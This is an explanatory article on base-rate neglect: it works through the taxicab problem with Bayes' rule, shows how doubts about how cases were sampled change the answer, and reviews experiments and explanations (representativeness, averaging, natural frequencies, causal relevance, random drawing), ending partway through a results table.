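# Base-rate neglect and how far to trust an account of how the data were sampled

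## Base rates, evidence and how cases come to be observed

A base rate is the share of a population that has some property, such as the share of adults with a certain disease or the share of a city's cabs that belong to one company. When people judge an individual case, they often give the base rate less weight than probability theory does, a pattern psychologists call base-rate neglect. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how the case and the evidence about it came to be observed.

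The usual example is the cab problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1972. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) gives this version. In a city with two cab companies, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. One night a cab causes an accident and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that the witness names each colour correctly about 80% of the time and mistakes it for the other about 20%. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

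The standard answer is 41%. The answer people most often give is 80%, as Tversky and Kahneman (1981) note in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*. (Their version swaps the two colours, which changes nothing in the arithmetic.)

### The standard solution

The answer is easiest to see in counts. Suppose there are 100 accidents of this kind, 15 involving Green cabs and 85 involving Blue ones, with the same witness at each one.

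| | Witness says "Green" | Witness says "Blue" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cab is Green | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cab is Blue | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness says "Green" 29 times and is right 12 times (41%). When the witness says "Blue", 68 of 71 reports are right (96%). The 80% figure is correct as an average over both kinds of report but far too high for reports of the rare colour. Blue cabs are so common that the witness mistakes 17 of them for Green, more than the 12 Green cabs the witness correctly recognises.

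Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. The rule combines two ingredients. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, here 0.15 for "the cab was Green". The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true: the witness says "Green" with probability 0.8 if the cab was Green and 0.2 if it was Blue. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the data favour the first hypothesis. Here it is 4. The probability that results from combining the two is the *posterior*. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

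posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.17

Odds of 12 to 17 correspond to a probability of 12/29, or 41%. The testimony nearly triples the probability that the cab was Green, but that probability was only 15% to begin with. Green would be the likelier colour only if the witness were right more than 85% of the time.

The 80% describes what the witness says given the cab's colour, but we need the probability of the colour given what the witness says. If the court had found that 80% of the cabs this witness calls Green really are Green, in traffic like the city's, that figure would already account for the base rate and the answer would be 80%. Bar-Hillel makes the general point that if statistics show directly how often a state accompanies a cue, the base rate of the state no longer matters once the cue is present.

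### What the solution takes for granted

Tversky and Kahneman present 41% as the correct answer to their taxicab problem "under some reasonable assumptions". In the blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the problem is not fully specified and that its solution relies on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling.

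One assumption is that the cab in the accident is like a random draw from the city's cabs. The 15% is the Green share of registered cabs, but the prior should be the Green share of cabs in accidents of this sort. The two shares are equal only if a Green cab is as likely as a Blue one to be in such an accident. If a Green cab is *r* times as likely, the prior odds become *r* × 15/85. With *r* = 2 the posterior rises from 41% to 59%, and with *r* = ½ it falls to 26%. A commenter on Gelman's post imagines that the larger company, with 85% of the cabs, has only 5 to 10% of the accidents because it hires strictly, tracks its cabs by GPS and docks drivers' pay for recklessness. At 10%, the smaller company's prior would be 90%, and the witness's report would raise it to 97%.

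Tversky and Kahneman also describe a variant in which the companies are about equal in size and the 85% and 15% are their shares of the city's cab accidents. The solver no longer has to assume equal accident rates, because the percentages are already shares of accidents. But the solver still has to assume that this accident is typical of the others, and a night-time hit-and-run may not be.

The other assumption is that the witness's report would have reached the court whatever it said. With a single witness, this assumption can be false without changing the answer. If a police officer throws away every "Blue" report and forwards every "Green" one, a "Green" report that arrives is still four times as probable if the cab was Green as if it was Blue, and the answer stays at 41%. With several witnesses, the answer can change. Suppose an investigator questions ten people, each right 80% of the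 time and independently of the rest, and tells the court only that "a witness saw a Green cab" if at least one of them says so. If the cab was Green, someone will almost certainly say so. If it was Blue, the probability that at least one of the ten gets it wrong is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.1 and the posterior to 17%, hardly above the base rate, even though the court hears the same true sentence and the witness is as accurate as before.

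The *sampling process* is the procedure that actually determined which cases or reports were observed. A *sampling story* is a claim about that process, such as "this cab is like a random draw from the city's cabs" or "the investigator asked ten people and passed on one answer". The standard solution treats one such story as certain.

### When the sampling story is uncertain

A reasoner who is unsure of the story can put the uncertainty into the likelihood. For each story, take the probability of the data if both the hypothesis and that story are true. Multiply it by the probability of the story given the hypothesis. Then add up the results over all the stories:

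P(data | H) = Σₛ P(s | H) × P(data | H, s)

Here H is the hypothesis, *s* runs over the rival sampling stories, and the terms P(s | H) are the *prior over sampling processes*, the probabilities the reasoner gives the stories before seeing the data. The stories have to be mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities, or the sum will be wrong.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely, whatever the colour of the cab, that there was one witness or that an investigator canvassed ten. The probability that a "Green" report reaches the court is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1.0 = 0.90 if the cab was Green, and ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.89 = 0.55 if it was Blue. The likelihood ratio is about 1.65, and the posterior probability that the cab was Green is about 23%. This is closer to the 17% for canvassing than to the 41% for a single witness, because a "Green" report is about three times as probable if the investigator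 canvassed ten witnesses, so receiving one makes canvassing more likely.

In this example, each story was equally probable under both hypotheses. The formula uses P(s | H) rather than P(s) because this isn't always true. Suppose the investigator works for the Blue company and canvasses ten people if a Blue cab was at fault, but otherwise has only one witness. A "Green" report now has probability 0.8 if the cab was Green and 0.89 if it was Blue. The posterior probability that the cab was Green is 14%, slightly below the base rate, so the report is weak evidence that the cab was Blue.

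The reasoning behind the formula is general. As Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*, being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names *c*. If *a* only rules out the possibility that *c* survives, his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But suppose *a* knows that the jailer never names *c* when he could name *b*. Then *b* must be the one who will be spared, and *a* is certain to die. To get this right, *a* needs a larger set of possibilities that covers both who will be executed and what the jailer would say in each case. He then conditions on what the jailer said and sums over whatever he doesn't care about.

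Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that this is difficult in practice. Often nobody knows how likely an informant was to say one thing or another, and sometimes even the possible messages are unclear until one arrives. The formula therefore shows what a reasoner needs to know about the sampling process, but not how to learn it.

### The figure, the draw and the delivery

Someone who distrusts the 41% may doubt the base rate, the claim that this case is a random draw from the population it describes, or the process that delivered the evidence. These doubts affect different parts of the calculation and have different effects on the result.

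Outside textbooks, a base rate is an estimate from an earlier sample. Welsh and Navarro (2007), in *Seeing is Believing*, list four reasons to trust a base rate less: the data may be from another place, old, collected by someone else, or too few. They imagine a traveller who has counted 999 swans across Europe, all white, and then flies to Australia, where the first swan is black. Now 99.9% of the swans counted are white, but nobody who knows that animals vary by region would give the next Australian swan a 99.9% chance of being white.

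For a single case, though, uncertainty about the Green share matters only if it changes the average. Someone who thinks the share is equally likely to be 5% or 25% still has a prior of 15% and gets 41% from the witness's report. But a suspicion that the register leaves out many of the Green company's newer cabs raises the prior.

An accurate base rate may not apply to a case that was not drawn at random from the population it describes. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, give the example of meeting a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party and trying to guess his profession. The national shares of the professions are a poor starting point because the guests are not a random sample of the nation's men. The same problem is more serious in medicine. Gigerenzer (1991) points out in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that patients mostly select themselves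 by having symptoms, so the prevalence of a disease in the general population may reveal little about whether a particular patient has it.

A base rate can still be useful when the case was not randomly sampled, so Gigerenzer and colleagues go too far in calling it irrelevant. Uneven selection multiplies the base-rate odds by a factor, as *r* did for the cabs. A guest who knew how much more likely a dean is to invite a given professor than a given plumber could correct the national figures and use them, though in most real cases the reasoner has only a rough idea of the factor. The base rate is irrelevant when the selection fixes the mix in advance, for example when an investigator picks equal numbers from each group. Keeping the base rate separate from the prior helps here, and Gigerenzer says psychologists often fail to do so. The prior goes into Bayes' rule, and the base rate is one of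 several pieces of information that can inform it.

Even when the prior is sound, the likelihoods depend on how the evidence was selected for reporting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had chosen those three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, a probability of 89%. If the speaker's rule was to list every head, then the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. The essay also warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because somebody filtered it. One has to work out how much the filter changes the weight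 a fact should get.

### Neglect and fallacy

*Base-rate neglect* describes people giving a stated base rate less weight than Bayes' rule does. Tversky and Kahneman apply "neglect" both to ignoring the base rate and to grossly underweighting it. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, observes that researchers nearly always model the pattern with a single number that reduces the prior's weight. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this number can be an exponent *w* on the prior odds. The answer to the cab problem is then 41% at *w* = 1, 63% at *w* = ½, and 80% at *w* = 0, where the base rate has no effect.

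The term *base-rate fallacy* implies that neglecting base rates is an error of reasoning. Gigerenzer and colleagues insist on distinguishing the neglect from the fallacy because calling the neglect an error assumes that the problem has one right answer. Welsh and Navarro likewise separate the finding that people underweight base rates from the claim that they are irrational, which they consider more questionable.

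In the cab problem, someone can arrive at 80% by overlooking the base rate, or by applying Bayes' rule with an even prior between the two companies, since a likelihood ratio of 4 times prior odds of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1. It is unclear what would justify an even prior. A person who accepts that 15% of the cabs are Blue would have to believe that a Blue cab is between five and six times as likely as a Green one to be in an accident of this kind, and nothing in the story suggests that. Simply treating the two companies as equal suspects is even harder to justify, because a company with more cabs on the road has more chances for one of them to hit somebody.

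## How far people underweight base rates, and why

A single answer to the cab problem is weak evidence of how much weight a person gave the base rate. Someone who answers 80% may have ignored the 15% base rate, as the answer suggests, or may have used it in full and trusted the witness far more than the court's test warranted. To tell which, a researcher has to vary the base rate or the evidence and check whether the answers change as much as Bayes' rule requires.

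### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave two groups the same evidence but different base rates. Both groups read that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each, and that the form contained five of these descriptions, picked at random. One group of 85 people read that the 100 professionals were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, while the other group, of 86, read that they were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was of Jack, a conservative 45-year-old who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants had to judge how likely it was that Jack was an engineer.

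The advantage of this design is that nobody needs to know how strongly the description points to an engineer. Call the likelihood ratio R. It is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

(R × 70/30) / (R × 30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

Someone who would answer 50% when the set contains 30 engineers should answer 84% when it contains 70. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. The difference was statistically significant, so the base rate did have an effect, equivalent to an exponent *w* of roughly 0.12 on the prior odds.

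People understood the base rate but stopped using it when given a description, even an uninformative one. When asked about a man drawn at random from the set, with no description, they correctly said 30% or 70%, depending on their group. They also read about Dick, an able and motivated man of 30, married without children, who is well liked by his colleagues and likely to succeed. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to carry no information about his profession, so the likelihood ratio should be 1 and the answers should again be 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

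Some later experiments reproduced the result for Dick, but in others people relied on the base rate, as they should. Experiments find neglect more consistently when the description is informative, although in many replications the base rate had a larger effect than it did in 1973.

In another experiment in the same article, 69 people estimated the base rates, meaning the share of American first-year graduate students in each of nine fields. Another 65 read a sketch of Tom W., an intelligent, orderly and rather cold student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked the fields by how closely he resembled the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Their rankings correlated almost perfectly with the resemblance rankings (0.97) and negatively with the estimated base rates (−0.65). More than 95%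 of them thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, though the estimated shares were 7% for the first and 20% for the second.

An accurate and revealing sketch could justify that ranking, but this one came from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material, and the students had little faith in such tests. Their median estimate was that predictions based on the tests would pick the right field 23% of the time. In a follow-up with five other sketches, Kahneman and Tversky told some people that predictions like theirs were right about 55% of the time and told others about 27%. The people who heard 27% were less confident in their first choices (56% against 70%), but their rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates. This is harder to defend than the original ranking, because a prediction should depend more on the base rate when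 the evidence is worse.

### Cabs and suicides

People also neglect the base rate in the cab problem, which contains no personality sketches. Bar-Hillel gave this and some 45 related problems to about 1,500 people, most of whom were given them in the Hebrew University's entrance exams and so had good reason to try. In the cab problem, 36% answered exactly 80%, which was also the median answer. Only about a tenth gave an answer close to 41%.

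Researchers have tried many variations, putting the witness before the base rate, changing the colours, changing both percentages, and replacing the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The most common answer still matched the witness's accuracy, even when the witness named the larger company, where the correct answer is 96% and 80% is too low. Excessive faith in witnesses therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because people leave out the base rate whether it supports or contradicts the witness.

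People might make this mistake because of the witness, without any general tendency to neglect base rates. They could reason that if the witness is right 80% of the time, this report is 80% likely to be right. Bar-Hillel therefore wrote a problem without a witness. In it, 80% of people aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and suicide is three times as common among single people as among married people. Of 100 suicides in this age group, how many were single?

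The correct answer is 43, because the odds are 3 × 20/80, or 3 to 4. Of the 37 people who answered, 43% said 75, which follows from the threefold rate alone and was also the median. Only six gave an answer between 30 and 50. Some people may have misread the problem, since 75 would be correct if the *number* of suicides, not the rate, were three times as high among single people. But answers were similar when Bar-Hillel stated each group's suicide rate explicitly. Across 14 versions and about 600 people, the most common answer was always the one people get by ignoring the base rate, though the share who gave it ranged from a quarter to four fifths.

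### Measuring the weight

The economist David Grether introduced the usual way of measuring neglect in 1980. His model puts one exponent on the prior odds, as above, and another on the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ʷ

Bayes' rule is the case in which both exponents are 1. Base-rate neglect is a *w* below 1. A *c* below 1 means that people draw too little from the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

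log posterior odds = *c* × log likelihood ratio + *w* × log prior odds

A researcher can estimate *c* and *w* by linear regression from answers to enough different problems, but not from answers to just one. An answer of 80% to the cab problem fits *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, which means ignoring the base rate. It fits *c* = 2.25 and *w* = 1 just as well, because 4 to the power of 2.25 is about 22.6, and 22.6 × 15/85 is about 4. Those values mean using the base rate in full and giving the witness's report more than twice its proper weight. When the witness named the larger company instead, people still answered 80%, as they would if they ignored the base rate. They would have answered 99% if they had used it in full and overweighted the witness that much.

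Most estimates of the exponents come from experiments with urns. The experimenter picks one of two urns with a stated probability, draws one or more chips from it, and asks which urn they came from. Pooling the published experiments gives a *w* of about 0.60, or 0.43 counting only those that paid people for accuracy, so paying people does not eliminate the neglect. People also underweight the evidence, with *c* about 0.70 after a single draw and lower still for larger samples.

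These two findings are compatible, because underweighting the base rate and underweighting the evidence are separate errors in Grether's model, and a person can make both. If the base rate and the evidence favor the same answer, both errors pull the estimate toward 50%. If they conflict, as in the cab problem, the errors push the estimate in opposite directions and partly cancel. When the evidence arrives piece by piece, the errors also accumulate, because each posterior is the prior for the next step. Experiments of this kind give a *w* of about 0.88. If that weight applies at every step, the original base rate has a weight of 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, after ten steps.

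Part of the measured neglect may be a reluctance to state probabilities near 0 or 100%. This would pull answers toward the middle whether the base rate or the evidence made the correct answer extreme. But it can't explain all of the neglect, because when two problems have the same correct answer but different base rates, this reluctance alone would lead to the same response in both, and people give less extreme responses in the problem with the more extreme base rate.

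Applied to the cab problem, the urn estimates of *c* = 0.70 and *w* = 0.60 give an answer of 48%, which is much closer to 41% than to 80%. So the typical neglect in urn experiments is too mild to account for the typical answer about the cabs, and something about the story must make the neglect worse. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (2025) reports data from 1988 in which the same 48 people, nearly all of them students, answered both kinds of question. With a single piece of evidence, the correct answers averaged 38%. The participants' answers averaged between 38% and 44% for the urns and between 60% and 77% for the cabs, though the problems had the same structure and the numbers were balanced across them.

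Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and similarly concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that the degree depends on the task. People use base rates more if they have learned them from experience, if the problem presents them as frequencies, and if the base rates are reliable and more informative than what is known about the individual. Koehler seems to be right about how people use base rates, though he also makes a separate argument, disputing that neglect is usually an error. Complete neglect is common in the cab problem, but that problem is unusually likely to produce it.

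### The range of problems and of people

Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, note that nearly all the evidence comes from a narrow range of problems with very low base rates, high hit rates and low false-alarm rates, such as a screening test for a rare cancer. They tested people on a wider range and found that the neglect persisted on average, though one group ignored the base rate almost entirely and another took it almost fully into account.

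Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, covered the range more systematically. In their task, a computer picks one of two boxes of red and blue balls and draws a ball from it. The chance of picking the left box and the share of red balls in each box could each be any multiple of 10% from 10% to 90%, which makes 729 combinations. Each of 291 people was given 30 combinations and, for each one, estimated the probability that the ball came from the left box if it was red and if it was blue.

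| Answer | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agrees with Bayes' rule | 12% |
| Ignores the base rate completely | 5% |
| Lies between these two | 25% |
| Lies outside that range | 57% |

The 5% is far below the 36% in Bar-Hillel's cab problem. Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider range of problems and to their plain description, which had no story to distract people. More than half of the answers fit neither Bayes' rule nor any degree of base-rate neglect. In 19% of all answers, people made the opposite mistake of repeating the base rate and ignoring the ball.

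Individuals' weights on the base rate averaged 0.45, with peaks near 0, 0.6 and 1. Some of the people at the peak near 1 may have been ignoring the evidence rather than following Bayes' rule, because the regression measures only how a person's departures from Bayes' rule vary with the base rate. Someone who always repeats the base rate departs from Bayes' rule by exactly the amount of evidence in the ball. That amount doesn't depend on the base rate, so the regression gives that person a weight of 1.

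Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) point out in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that researchers usually assume a person's prior is the stated base rate. If the person doubts that figure or remembers it vaguely, correct reasoning from their actual prior will look like neglect. Howe's team therefore asked people to draw their priors. In the first experiment, 107 people adjusted the bars of a chart to show how likely they thought each possible share of red chips in a bag was. They then saw five chips, four of them red, and adjusted the bars again.

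Howe and colleagues modelled the prior behind the second chart as a mixture:

prior used = β × prior stated + (1 − β) × flat prior

A flat prior treats every share of red chips as equally likely, so β = 0 means that a person ignored the chart they had just drawn. About half of participants had a β below 0.1, and only 18% had one above 0.9. Roughly half gave the chips too little weight, but people who neglected their priors were as likely as the rest to do this.

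The third experiment tested whether people neglected these priors because nobody had told them what to expect. Some people again drew their own prior, and others received a ready-made chart that matched the average of the priors drawn in the first experiment. Among those who drew their own, 44% ignored the prior and 23% used it almost fully, compared with 26% and 41% among those who received the chart. People therefore gave more weight to a prior they were given than to one they had drawn, which makes some sense if they had little confidence in their own. A Bayesian would use the mixture formula if they thought the stated prior had a probability β of being right and otherwise had no idea what to expect. A low β could mean either that people failed to use the prior or that they had a low opinion of it, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

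### A second base rate

All these measures concern how common the *outcome* is. In August 2026, Shavit proposed that people also neglect the base rate of the *cue*, the evidence from which they predict the outcome. In the cab problem, the cue is a report of "Green", and the correct answer of 41% comes from dividing the 12 correct "Green" reports by all 29 "Green" reports. People who skip this division, or do it only partially, will mistake a common cue for a predictive one.

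Suppose one symptom occurs in 24 patients, 18 of whom have a disease, and another occurs in 8 patients, 6 of whom have it. The symptoms predict the disease equally well, since 75% of patients with either one have it. But the common symptom has appeared with the disease three times as often, and people tend to judge such a cue as stronger. Psychologists who study how people learn associations have known this as the cue-density effect since about 1980. In an experiment by Vadillo and colleagues (2011) that Shavit discusses, the outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time, yet people gave higher predictions for the frequent one.

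Shavit writes both corrections into one equation for the strength of a judgment:

strength = *g* × [log P(cue | outcome) + *a* × log P(outcome) − *b* × log P(cue)]

*g* is a scale factor, *a* is the weight on the outcome's base rate, and *b* is the weight on the cue's base rate. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the bracket equals the logarithm of P(outcome | cue), as Bayes' rule requires. Ordinary base-rate neglect corresponds to *a* below 1, and the cue-density effect to *b* below 1.

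Many experiments therefore cannot detect the second kind of neglect. If people only choose whether the cab was Green or Blue, they compare two outcomes after the same report, so the term for how common the report is appears on both sides and cancels, whatever the value of *b*. To measure *b*, a researcher has to ask for a rating or have people choose between two cues that differ in frequency.

That part is algebra. The proposal's central empirical claim is that people give the two base rates different weights, *a* and *b*, so a model with a single weight for both would fit their judgments worse. Nobody has tested this yet. Shavit describes an experiment that would, and acknowledges that several other mechanisms could produce the cue-density effect. For now, the equation is useful for organising known effects, and it is a reason to be careful about what a forced choice can measure.

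### Resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people neglect base rates because they judge probability by *representativeness*, meaning how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. Jack seems just as much like an engineer when the set contains fewer engineers. On this account, people use a base rate when they have nothing else to go on and drop it once they have a description, even an uninformative one. Dick resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally, so people put the chance that he is an engineer at 50%.

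This fits the ranking for Tom W. extremely well, but it doesn't explain the results on the cab and suicide problems, where there is no stereotype to match. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues made a related suggestion, that vivid details about a person crowd out dull statistics. That doesn't explain the suicide problem either, because both pieces of information there are dull statistics and one still crowds out the other.

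Even with personality sketches, it is hard to tell whether people overlook the base rate or think the sketch is much more informative. A person who believes that Jack's hobbies are 50 times as common among engineers should say 96% when 30 of the 100 men are engineers. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* addresses this by having participants first estimate how likely the description would be in each group, which yields a likelihood ratio for each participant. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) tested with 438 students whether people prefer stereotypes because they find them more diagnostic or more salient, or because using a base rate takes deliberation. As their title indicates, prompting students to deliberate made them use the base rates more, which shouldn't happen if people mean resemblance when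 they talk about probability.

### Adding where Bayes' rule multiplies

Another explanation is that people take the base rate into account but combine it with the evidence incorrectly. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, attributes this to limited working memory, which leads people to consider one piece of information at a time and adjust their estimate after each. If they don't change the size of each adjustment to reflect what else they know, their final estimate is a sum or a weighted average.

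Under Bayes' rule, how far the same evidence moves a probability depends on where the probability starts. A witness with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% by 30 points, one of 15% by 26 points and one of 1% by only 3 points. An adjustment of a fixed size could be fairly accurate in the first two cases but would then be far too large in the third. If people adjust this way, their worst errors should come with very rare outcomes, which textbook problems tend to use.

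In Bar-Hillel's problems with two witnesses, people clearly averaged the witnesses' reports. In one problem, a witness with 80% accuracy says the cab was Green and a witness with 70% accuracy says it was Blue. The first report alone suggests an 80% chance of Green, and the second alone suggests 30%. Of the 27 people who answered, 14 gave the midpoint, 55%, and all but one answered between 50% and 60%. With the 15% base rate for Green, the correct answer is 23%. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, halfway between 80% and 70%. But two independent witnesses who agree are stronger evidence than either alone. Their reports would justify an answer of 90% without a base rate and 62% with it.

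So people can combine two uncertain sources, and they do it by averaging. Stengard and colleagues found the same among individuals, with an additive model best describing those who nearly ignored the base rate and a Bayesian model best describing the others. Averaging doesn't explain why the base rate gets so little weight. In these two problems it got none, while the witnesses shared the weight about equally.

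### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and his colleague Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people underweight base rates largely because of how the numbers are presented. The cab problem gives percentages with different bases, since 15% of all cabs are Green and the witness reports "Green" for 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs. They call counts from 100 accidents, such as the 12 Green cabs among 29 "Green" reports, *natural frequencies*. These counts already reflect the base rate, because few of the 100 cabs are Green, so a person who compares the 12 with the 29 cannot neglect it.

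Giving people natural frequencies instead of probabilities helps a lot, but most answers are still wrong. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 articles in 2017 and found that about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies.

Gigerenzer argues that counts help because human minds developed to handle counts of events, not percentages. Another explanation is that counts make the relation between sets easy to see. For example, the 12 correct reports are part of the 29 reports, which are part of the 100. If so, anything else that made the sets visible would also help. McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams improved answers in both formats, which somewhat favours this second explanation. Counts also leave less arithmetic to do, so part of the gain may have little to do with how people think about base rates.

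Merely asking about frequencies did not reduce neglect in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, where half of the problems asked about relative frequencies over a long series of cases and the rest asked about the probability of one case. In the standard cab problem with one witness, the average answer was 60% with probabilities and 77% with frequencies, while the correct answer was 38%. This result is consistent with both views, since a percentage of a long series is still a percentage and the sets are no easier to see.

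### Relevance and causes

Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore a base rate because they think it doesn't matter. On her account, they rank information by how relevant it seems and rely on the most relevant, combining two pieces only if both seem about equally relevant. In a study she cites, Lyon and Slovic asked people to choose among reasoned arguments that only the base rate mattered in the cab problem, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument, that both mattered, was one of the options.

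Bar-Hillel suggests that information seems more relevant when it is about the particular case or when people can see it as part of a cause. The witness, for example, saw the cab in question. Single people's higher suicide rate suggests that something about being single leads to suicide, whereas the fact that most adults are married doesn't seem to cause anything. If this is right, it should be possible to eliminate neglect without changing the numbers, by making either the base rate seem more relevant or the other evidence less so.

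Bar-Hillel tried both. In the motor problem, two motors drive a pumping station. Motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that identifies the faulty motor four times out of five points to B. The base rate here describes the motors themselves and makes A seem unreliable. The intercom problem keeps the two cab companies, but no witness saw the cab's colour. The victim only heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have.

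| Problem | Base rate | Evidence | Median answer | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cab | 15% of cabs are Green | Witness, 80% accurate | 80% | 41% |
| Suicide | 20% of young adults are single | Suicide three times as common among the single | 75% | 43% |
| Motor | Motor B caused 15% of breakdowns | Device, 80% accurate | 40% | 41% |
| Intercom | 15% of cabs are Green | Intercoms in 80% of Green cabs, 20% of Blue | 48% | 41% |

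The medians for the motor and intercom problems are close to correct, but people weren't necessarily applying Bayes' rule. Their answers were widely scattered, and many were consistent with a weighted average of the two numbers. The manipulation also worked unevenly. Bar-Hillel ran seven problems of these two kinds with the same numbers but different stories, and the medians ranged from 38% to 75%.

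Her account can also predict which of two base rates people will use. In the dream problem, 80% of adults say that they dream and 20% that they never do, and in close to 70% of married couples both spouses are in the same class. People were asked how likely it is that the husband of Mrs X, who doesn't dream, doesn't dream either. The most common answer, from 24 of 59 people, was 70%, presumably because the figure suggests that dreamers tend to marry dreamers. But if couples formed at random, both spouses would dream in 64% of them and neither in 4%, so 68% would match anyway. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence that people tend to marry someone in the same class, and the answer should be about 20%. Many people ignored the share of adults who never dream and used the statistic that seemed to describe a cause.

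The weakness of the account is that Bar-Hillel had no independent measure of relevance. She didn't ask people in these experiments how relevant they found each piece of information, and she says she offers no theory of what they will find relevant. Without a measure or a theory, it is too easy to decide after the fact that whatever people used must have seemed relevant to them.

Krynski and Tenenbaum proposed a more specific version in 2007, in which people build a causal model of the situation and have trouble with any statistic that has no place in it, whether or not it is the base rate. Problems about medical tests usually give a false-positive rate without saying what produces a false positive. When they explained that a harmless cyst could also cause a positive mammogram, more people reached the correct answer.

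The best-known evidence for the causal explanation is Tversky and Kahneman's variant of the cab problem, in which the companies are equal in size and one has 85% of the accidents. People neglect this base rate much less, and the usual interpretation is that they think that company's drivers are reckless. But the effect isn't always large. The 1988 participants also answered a causal version, which gave figures for drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents, and their average answer with one witness was still at least 60%.

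The variant also has a simpler interpretation. The share of accidents is very nearly the prior already, whereas using the share of cabs as the prior requires a further assumption. The motor problem has the same feature, since its 15% is a share of breakdowns, not of motors. People who use these figures more than the share of cabs may be responding to a cause, or they may have noticed that the figures are about the right kind of event. The intercom problem is a better test because people used the base rate even though it was still the plain share of cabs. In that problem, Bar-Hillel had instead made the evidence less compelling.

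## Doubt about whether the case was drawn at random

People may also give a base rate little weight because they doubt that it applies to the case they are judging. In the engineer–lawyer problem, the split of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers matters because someone supposedly drew Jack's description at random from the 100 in the file. If the psychologists had instead deliberately chosen an engineer's description, the split would have no bearing on Jack's profession. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a German television programme in which a panel guesses a guest's job. A panel that started from the national shares of the professions would do badly, because the producers choose the guests and favour rare jobs.

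In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told their participants that the descriptions were drawn at random, but they had actually written Jack's to fit the American stereotype of an engineer and Dick's to fit neither profession. A participant who suspected this would have had a good reason to ignore the base rate. Gigerenzer and colleagues think such stereotyped descriptions may have made people suspicious, but they point out that nobody had asked participants whether they were.

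### Drawing the description by hand

To test whether the random draw mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues told some participants about it and had others do the drawing themselves. The 97 participants, students at the University of Constance, each judged six descriptions. Two were the descriptions of Jack and Dick from the 1973 experiment. The other four described real people, one engineer and three lawyers, and were written by their close friends.

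Forty-eight of the students repeated the original experiment, reading on a questionnaire that the descriptions were drawn at random from a set with 30% or 70% engineers. For the other 49, the experimenter laid out ten sheets, each with a description on one side and a letter on the other, E for engineer or L for lawyer. Three sheets had an E and seven an L, or the reverse. The experimenter folded the sheets, dropped them into an empty urn and shook it. The student drew one and handed it back, and the experimenter unfolded it so that the student could read the description but not the letter. They did this six times, with a new urn each time.

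| | Read that the draw was random | Made the draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer with 30% engineers | 46.8% | 43.9% |
| Average answer with 70% engineers | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Effect of the base rate | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Shortfall from Bayes' rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Index of base-rate use | 0.35 | 0.63 |

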